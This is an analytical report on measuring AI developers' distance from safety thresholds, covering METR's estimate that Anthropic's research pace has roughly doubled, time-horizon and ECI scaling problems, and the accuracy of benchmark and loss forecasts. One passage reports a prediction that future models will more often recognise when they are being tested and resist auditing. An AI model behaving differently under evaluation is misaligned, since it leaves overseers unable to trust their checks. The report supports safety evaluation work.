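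*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings progress that would otherwise take two. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that a substantial part of it comes from automation rather than extra staff or computation, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

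The doubling counts if Anthropic will "observe or expect" it. Zinner gives a good reason for including expectation. The research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in benchmark scores, so a company that waited for the scores would make its safety decision too late.

This threshold is hard to apply to a single training run because it depends on the company's overall pace of improvement, which staff cannot measure by testing one checkpoint. A model can score exactly as forecast and still take the company over the threshold if it arrives ahead of the previous trend or speeds up later research.

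### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

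Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. The published part of their case relies on Anthropic's AECI index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would imply roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

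The 95% confidence interval on the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is far wider than the gap between 1.9 and the threshold of 2. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

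METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly read much of it in several ways. Brinsa writes that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers can therefore partly check the estimate of about two, but they largely have to trust the judgement about its causes.

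Under Anthropic's rule, the doubling counts only if AI plausibly explains much of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI alone brought the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. That is less than double, but the rule doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

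Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, offers a rough way to check the attribution. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats overall progress as the product of training computation and better methods. If computation grows at its usual rate, better methods must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up fourfold to find methods twice as fast, and ninefold to find them three times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress today would take a labour speed-up of around ten times.

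Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about twelve times faster. This is close to ten, but the figure comes from informal polls in which staff added emoji reactions to Slack messages, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this sort of evidence in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

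### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers another explanation for the faster pace, one that requires little help from AI researchers. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025, and that change is visible in public scores without Anthropic's internal data.

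The usual explanation for OpenAI's speedup was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited it to AI agents doing research, since agents in 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be the same gain arriving a year later. Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry's best models have not sped up twice to reach four times the original pace.

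If this reading is right, Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, but the second part of its test is not met because AI did not cause the doubling. The next training run would also be less worrying, since progress from a better training method may continue at the new rate, whereas progress should keep accelerating if models are speeding up the research.

METR acknowledges that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which supports part of this reading. OpenAI's data may support it too. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) observes that OpenAI's researchers had greatly increased their use of AI and the amount of code they changed, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI assistance were doubling the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a clearer effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good.

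The unreleased models are evidence against the simplest alternative, that there was a single jump and progress then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the internal models rule it out. dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. Neither argument refutes nostalgebraist, who already accepts a lasting change of pace and disputes only its cause. METR's evidence about the cause is mostly redacted, so the public record can't settle the question. If progress at Anthropic accelerates further during 2027 without another change in training method, that would be hard to explain as a late gain from reasoning.

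### Anthropic's declaration

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also thought the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

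METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. An estimate of 1.97 is 0.03 below the threshold of 2, and nothing in METR's later analysis suggests that anyone can measure the pace that precisely.

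Zinner traces how Anthropic's filings changed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its general pace of improvement, not the observed abilities of its existing models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing concerned where the company's research is heading.

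After reading METR's report and the policy, Cotra thought observed progress had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not claim this in its declaration, so the declaration is a forecast. The filing does not specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast that triggered the safety threshold.

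### Whether anyone can measure the distance

METR's time horizon is the most familiar attempt at a scale with meaningful units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR gives each model a suite of tasks and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when t equals h.

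The method works well when the suite contains many tasks shorter than h and many longer. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long. The upper bound is about 6.5 times the lower bound, or 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons double every four months. At that pace, the interval spans nearly eleven months of progress. A danger threshold of 40 hours would be well above the central estimate but still within the interval.

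The estimated time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, changed substantially when METR changed its analysis. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to just over 7 hours. In another exercise, METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated time horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. The human completion times used to measure task length are also uncertain. When METR's researchers estimated a task's length without timing anyone, about 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

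METR's update of 20 November added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale, though their lengths are partly estimates. The open-ended tasks included designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A model can therefore have a very long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark and still be weak at choosing what to research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

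Even with better tasks, equal steps on the time-horizon scale would not mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

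Lewis argues that every available scale has a version of this fault. ECI assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and relates the score to C − D by an assumed curve, the standard S-shaped one. On that curve, a model scoring 88% is 2 units above the benchmark and one scoring 27% is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. That distance depends on the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the scores equally well but would space the models differently. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

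Lewis's argument mostly doesn't affect rankings. A developer that knows an earlier model was over a threshold can still infer that a new model with higher scores on the relevant tests is probably over it too. The developer can also study how many points its past forecasts were off by, even if it's unclear how much ability a point represents. But it can't assume that a 5-point error among weaker models implies a 5-point error near the threshold, where 5 points may represent a much larger change in ability.

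The problem is worst for Anthropic's research threshold, because "twice as fast" compares two intervals on the scale. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty illustrates Lewis's objection. The same objection weakens nostalgebraist's alternative, which also compares slopes on ECI.

### The distance that remains

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their models as over the novice threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Their models may still be below the threshold for new weapons, but no public scale measures how far. Google DeepMind claimed in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the danger threshold, but that claim doesn't apply to a more capable model now in training.

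OpenAI has no usable margin before its High threshold for cyberattacks, and since its finding about Astra, it should not assume it has any before Critical. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so its distance can't be measured. Google DeepMind's 2025 result was below its threshold, but it had already triggered an alert, which suggests the gap was small.

Anthropic has declared that it is over its threshold for AI research. It still appears to be some distance from having a model that could replace its research staff, since the Mythos 5.2 system card says that model does not seem close to doing so. OpenAI's Critical threshold is probably further off as well. It requires progress at roughly five times the 2024 pace, while the highest multiple that METR said would not surprise it at Anthropic was three. Because these figures concern different companies and use different baselines,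 they suggest that some distance remains but don't measure it precisely enough to compare with a forecast error.

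## How accurately developers predict test scores from smaller runs

Developers have to compare a model's distance from a danger threshold with the errors in their forecasts. Most published errors come from ordinary tests, such as school science questions and short programming problems, and from models much smaller than the ones that might be dangerous. On these tests, the better methods miss by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, but this figure depends on how far ahead the researchers predicted and which tests they chose. Near the top or bottom of a test's scale, a 2-point error can represent a large error in ability.

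### Predicting a score directly or in two steps

In the direct method, a developer trains a series of small models with increasing amounts of computation and gives each one the test. It then fits a curve to the scores and extends the curve to the computation planned for the large model. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, use the curve

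−log Q = A / Cᵅ

where Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the computation, and A and α are constants that differ from test to test. Suppose a small model scores 37% and a model with ten times the computation scores 55%. The left-hand side, in natural logarithms, has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. Each further tenfold increase should multiply it by 0.6 again, which gives scores of 70% and then 81%. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

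The two-step method goes through a loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, begin with the "task loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the text of a test's correct answers. They predict it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

E, like the constant c in OpenAI's loss curve, is the part that never shrinks. They then convert the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

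accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constants a, b, k and L₀ set the curve's height, steepness and position, and the researchers fit them to the small models' results. On a hypothetical test with four options, accuracy runs from 25% to 100%, the curve's midpoint is at a loss of 0.9, and k is −5. A predicted loss of 0.8 then gives a predicted accuracy of 72%. If the loss turns out to be 0.7, the model scores 80%, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss leads to an error of 8 percentage points in the predicted accuracy.

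The two-step method is attractive because the task loss often falls steadily while the score is still barely moving. Checkpoints from the small runs also supply extra data, so Bhagia and colleagues had about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy to fit their S-curve, even though they trained only 16 small models. But the forecaster has to extend two curves, and either can be wrong.

### GPT-4, Llama 3 and the model ladders

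OpenAI used the direct method to forecast GPT-4's programming performance across a thousandfold gap in computation. It sorted the HumanEval problems it had kept into six groups by difficulty. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not give the errors in points for the programming forecast or for its loss forecast across a ten-thousandfold gap, so nobody can compare their accuracy with that of later forecasts.

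Meta used the two-step method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from school science. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small runs used up to 10²² arithmetic operations and the full run used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. Meta called the forecast quite accurate and wrote that it "only slightly underestimates" the final performance, but did not state by how much.

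This is the longest extrapolation of a test score among the published results discussed here, but only its first step, from computation to loss, relied entirely on the small runs. To fit the S-curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more computation than the small runs and so provided data closer to the target. Meta showed the result for only one test.

Bhagia and colleagues used a "ladder" of small models to predict how two larger models would score on eight multiple-choice tests. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the other. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the computation used for the two targets combined. Its largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, used about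 an eightieth of the first target's computation and a two-hundredth of the second's.

The errors behind these averages varied widely by test. On four tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, the error was under 2 points. On ARC Challenge, both forecasts were about 17% below the actual scores, which would be 10 points for a model that scored 60%. On the easier version of that test, they were 9% and 11% too low. All four forecasts were too low because the researchers had expected the task loss to be higher than it was. Meta had predicted ARC Challenge scores well across a much larger gap, so one developer's success in predicting a test does not show that another can do the same.

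A forecast's final error can also be small by luck, because errors in its two steps can cancel. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ, a reading test, out of their main eight tests because its results were noisy, but they still reported the forecast errors on it for the 7-billion-parameter model. The loss forecast was off by 11%, and the S-curve was off by 4% even when given the true loss. These errors largely cancelled, so the combined forecast missed by less than 2%. The errors were larger when they used the same ladder to predict a 32-billion-parameter model.

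### Newer methods and shorter gaps

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the direct method is better than the two-step one. In 130 experiments, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve tests. They fitted their curves to the runs below 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work out and answer in its own words. They report the size of these errors but not their sign, so we can't tell how often the models beat the forecasts.

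They also tried the two-step method on their own data, where it missed by 4.7 points with an S-curve, compared with 1.5 points for the direct method. The two-step curves often fitted the small models more closely but predicted the large ones less accurately, so a close fit to past models is poor evidence that a forecast will hold.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data in a single step. The two results only partly conflict, because the teams used different equations and predicted across very different gaps in computation. Krajewski and colleagues also held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed in their main tests, whereas Bhagia and colleagues varied it. There is a good case for the direct method when a developer's next model uses the same recipe and about six times as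 much computation as the last one, but nobody has shown that the method keeps its advantage when the next model uses 200 times as much.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of other training runs to learn the shapes that scores tend to follow, instead of using a fixed equation. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a run, together with the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Across 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 points for S-curves that predict scores from pretraining loss. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

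The gap in this experiment was at most fivefold. On MMLU, the S-curves had an error of 3.6 points, only slightly smaller than the 3.9 points from always predicting the average score from past runs. The neural network's error was 2.0 points, but about half of its apparent precision on this test came from how little the models' scores varied.

The network's most useful feature for a safety decision is that it gives a range as well as a central forecast. A developer needs a range to estimate the chance of a large underprediction, which can't be determined from an average error alone. In Hu and colleagues' test, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not produce calibrated ranges.

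Patel and colleagues forecast further ahead within a single run, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 pretraining steps of the open model OLMo-3-7B to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. Their method, which measures how well a model follows an expert's written solution, had an average error of 2.4 points over ten multiple-choice tests. A forecast from pretraining loss had an error of 5.9 points. A direct method that fits an S-curve to the logarithm of computation, which they credit to Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), had an error of 5.5 points.

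However, the new method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on computation was almost exactly right. A forecaster can't know in advance which method will be best on a particular test. Patel and colleagues also found that their expert-solution measure followed a smooth trend on hard reasoning problems, which continued as post-training computation nearly doubled. But they did not use that trend to forecast scores on those problems.

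To predict scores on tests where the model has to write out an answer, developers may need a smaller run that uses at least about a hundredth of the target run's computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines this by backtesting, which means predicting the known result of the model trained with the most computation from the results of models trained with less. On one benchmark, forecasts were useful when the largest of these smaller models used at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. When all of them used less than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

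### Predicting the upper edge

The recent forecasts above all predict the most likely score for models in pretraining. A developer worried about a threshold needs to know how high the model could score after good post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closer to estimating this. They gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models on six tests and estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at each level of pretraining computation. At 10²⁴ operations, that score was 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 54% on the hardest problems of a mathematics test.

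They then fitted the edge to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The share of later models below the edge differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an edge fitted without accounting for computation. These are errors in the share of models, not in test scores. Because the share below the edge can be at most 2 points too high, an average error of 2.2 means that in some cases it was more than 2 points too low, so more than twice the intended 2% of models beat the edge.

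Zhang and colleagues restricted this check to amounts of computation that both periods covered, so it measures whether the edge lasts as methods improve, not whether it extends to a larger model. The edge stayed fairly stable on four of the six tests, including GPQA, but kept rising on mathematics. They estimate that the upper edge in mathematics for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. A ceiling based on the early edge would therefore have been about 90 points too low for later models of that size.

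### Tests without a smooth curve

The evidence least favourable to predicting test scores from smaller runs comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which plotted scores on 46 tests from an earlier study against pretraining loss. Scores on only 18 of the tests (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly.

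This paper doesn't quite show that most such forecasts fail, although Patel and colleagues cite it for that claim. Lourie and colleagues sorted curves by shape and did not measure how far any forecast missed, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. They also counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, although the two-step method assumes an S-shape, so the 39% may understate how well methods that fit S-curves work.

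Their other finding, which is harder to rebut, is that the trend differed between two research groups on three of the ten tests both had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' setups differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. A developer therefore can't rely on a published curve and has to establish that its own small runs predict its large ones. The curve may no longer apply if the developer changes the training data or method between the small runs and the large run.

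This should also affect how people read the average errors of 2 to 4 points. Bhagia and colleagues excluded two tests because the results were too noisy, and Krajewski and colleagues left out individual results less than 5 points above random guessing. Both choices are reasonable for fitting a curve, but the resulting errors describe forecasts for tests with fairly smooth, predictable scores, and developers can't choose which dangerous capabilities to forecast by how predictable the scores are.

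Some prediction error comes from poorly tuned small runs, which a developer can fix. Small models are very sensitive to the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts its parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no scaling law for pretraining loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could then predict the loss of a model eight times as large as the largest of these.

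Careful tuning did not make longer forecasts reliable. When the researchers repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Chance differences among the small runs were enough to cause this, without any change in method or sudden new ability. These forecasts were of pretraining loss, which is easier to predict than a test score.

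### How much ability a 2-point error represents

A percentage point does not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on a test. The standard S-shaped curve, which ECI also uses, relates a score p to a model's ability x, measured relative to the difficulty of the test:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so x = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model that scores 50% has an ability of zero on this scale. A small error in the score, divided by p(1 − p), gives the approximate error in ability, where p is the score as a fraction. At 50% accuracy, a 2-point error is therefore 0.02 / 0.25, or 0.08 units of ability. At 95%, the same error is 0.02 / 0.0475, or 0.42 units, more than five times as much.

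That calculation treats the curve as straight over the 2 points. The curve bends sharply near the top, so the size of the error in units depends on its direction. A forecast of 95% is 0.36 units too high if the model scores 93%, and 0.53 units too low if it scores 97%. The table gives the exact figures for a model that beats its forecast by 2 points.

| Forecast score | Actual score | Underprediction in units of ability |
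|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 82% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 97% | 0.53 |
| 97% | 99% | 1.12 |

The same error in forecasting a model's ability can produce a larger miss on a hard test than on an easy one. Suppose a developer forecasts 95% on an easy biology test and 50% on a hard one, and the same underlying ability determines both scores. If the model gets 97% on the easy test, it would get 63% on the hard one. The developer would have missed by 2 points on the easy test and 13 on the hard one.

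Multiple-choice tests can hide large errors in predicted ability when scores are low. Guessing alone earns 25% on a test with four options, so a score of 30% is closer to the bottom of the scale than it looks. After rescaling so that guessing counts as zero, 30% becomes less than 7%, and a gain of 2 points on the original scale represents about 0.37 units of ability instead of 0.09. The small errors on MMLU in Hu and colleagues' experiments may be larger in ability than they look, since small models often score close to chance on that test. The same may be true of the prediction for Llama 3 on ARC Challenge, where scores can be near the top of the scale. GPT-4 had already scored 96% on that test in 2023, and for a model at that level, a slight underestimate in points could be a substantial one in ability.

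As with ECI, the exact units depend on the choice of curve, but on any curve that flattens at both ends, a point near either end of the test's scale represents a larger difference in ability than a point in the middle. Developers should therefore convert their past errors into units of ability before applying them to a model near a threshold, or at least use only errors from the same part of the scale.

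### Tests that resemble dangerous capabilities

Many of the tests in these studies have little to do with dangerous capabilities. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a reluctant dog. PIQA, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA also test common sense, and both versions of ARC test school science. Accurate forecasts of these scores show that forecasting can work, but they give little reason to expect equally accurate forecasts of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

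MMLU and GPQA are somewhat closer because they test academic and scientific knowledge, so a forecast of a low score could help rule the danger out. The tests closest to cyberattacks are HumanEval and LBPP, both sets of short programming problems. Krajewski and colleagues missed by 1.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on LBPP, though the LBPP scores were so low that 1.5 points was 13% of the actual result. Unlike these short problems, an attack on a defended network takes a long series of decisions in which one mistake can undo the rest.

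None of the newer studies predicted scores on tasks of that length. Hu and colleagues used only tests with fixed answer options, and Patel and colleagues did not try their method on models acting as agents. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* comes closest because it forecasts GPT-4's performance as an agent, but GPT-4 was released in 2023 and the tasks were far easier than those given to today's agents.

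Small models may all score zero on the most dangerous tasks. The direct method then has no curve to extend, and its equation fails because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers can sometimes solve this by changing the format of the test. Bhagia and colleagues found that models below several billion parameters could not reliably pick the letter of the right option, so the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each answer. That worked because a multiple-choice question has a short correct answer, but a task such as breaking into a network has no equally simple substitute.

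Repeated attempts can reveal a low success rate. Krajewski and colleagues modelled how programming scores rise when a model has many tries at each problem, and predicted the results with an average error of 2.8 points. But finding rare successes takes many attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of its first 100, and 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%. Running thousands of attempts is practical when a computer can mark a short program in seconds, but much less so when each attempt is a simulated attack lasting hours or a laboratory plan that an expert has to grade.

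The two-step method can still follow the task loss while the score is zero, but it can't determine the loss at which the score will start to rise. Imagine three small models with task losses of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, all of which score zero, and a forecast loss of 0.7 for the large model. An S-curve with k = −40 and its midpoint at a loss of 0.8 fits the three results almost perfectly, and so does one with its midpoint at 0.4. For the large model, the first curve gives a score of 98% and the second gives zero. Bhagia and colleagues stabilized their curves by adding an artificial data point, a score of 100% at a loss of zero, but that wouldn't help here because both curves already pass through that point.

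## Whether pretraining loss shows which capabilities are coming

Pretraining loss has two advantages over test scores as a warning signal. Developers can forecast it more accurately, and it keeps falling while a model still scores zero on the hardest tasks. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies base safety limits partly on pretraining loss. But a forecast of loss gives warning of a dangerous ability only if models with the same loss have similar abilities, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that they often don't.

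### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki's case depends on the view that a model gains its intelligence by learning to predict a very large body of data. Developers appear to use many techniques to produce particular skills, but Pachocki argues that these techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If he is right, a model that predicts better should be more capable in general, and loss would remain a usable measure even if AI systems took over most of the work of developing new ones.

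OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, although this let competitors see where the company stood. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the series as evidence that developers are still finding ways to improve pretraining.

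If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37% (the geometric mean over all tokens). That probability was 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. It would be about 50% at 0.68 to 0.7, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities that he can't name. A rise from 47% to 50% doesn't show which problems a model will solve for the first time.

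In the passage that Davidmanheim reproduces, Pachocki also predicts that models at that level will be harder to check, because today's main methods of auditing a model's behaviour will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. His common limits are meant to address this. One milestone he suggests for going beyond a limit is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

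*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged with the idea of limiting perplexity. Companies' losses are hard to compare, a loss isn't connected to any test that staff could act on, and progress outside pretraining doesn't count. Nobody knows the floor either, which is presumably the loss that would remain however well a developer trained the model, like the constant c in OpenAI's scaling law. The floor determines what share of the reducible loss a given fall removes. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about a quarter of it if the floor were 0.5, but nearly two thirds if the floor were 0.65.

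Experience gives the proposal some support. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But people matched those advances to the losses afterwards, and nobody had predicted that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at a loss of 0.76.

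### The change of pace in 2026

In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses, plotted by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that appears in OpenAI's chart.

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 had started from a loss of 0.90 and extended the old slope for nine months. They would have predicted a fall of 0.022 × 0.75, or about 0.017, to 0.883 in November. On the new slope, the loss falls by 0.156 × 0.75, or 0.117, to 0.783. The error of 0.10 is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the old pace, a fall of 0.117 would have taken OpenAI more than five years.

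The size of the speed-up is uncertain because it depends on few models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR estimates it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Even at the low end, loss would have fallen by 0.066 in nine months, four times the drop expected from the old slope.

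The forecasts that failed here were forecasts by date, unlike those that developers make from small runs. OpenAI's staff knew how much computation they planned to use and which new methods they had adopted, so they may have predicted every one of these losses correctly. Outsiders were at risk of a large error, as was anyone inside the company who had to decide a year ahead when stronger safeguards should be ready. A developer now at 0.76 would reach the start of Pachocki's range in less than five months at the new pace, compared with more than two and a half years at the old one.

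### Explanations for the faster fall

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is very close to METR's break. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. OpenAI could have used its accumulated computation on progressively larger models during that time. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat and criticises METR for omitting it.

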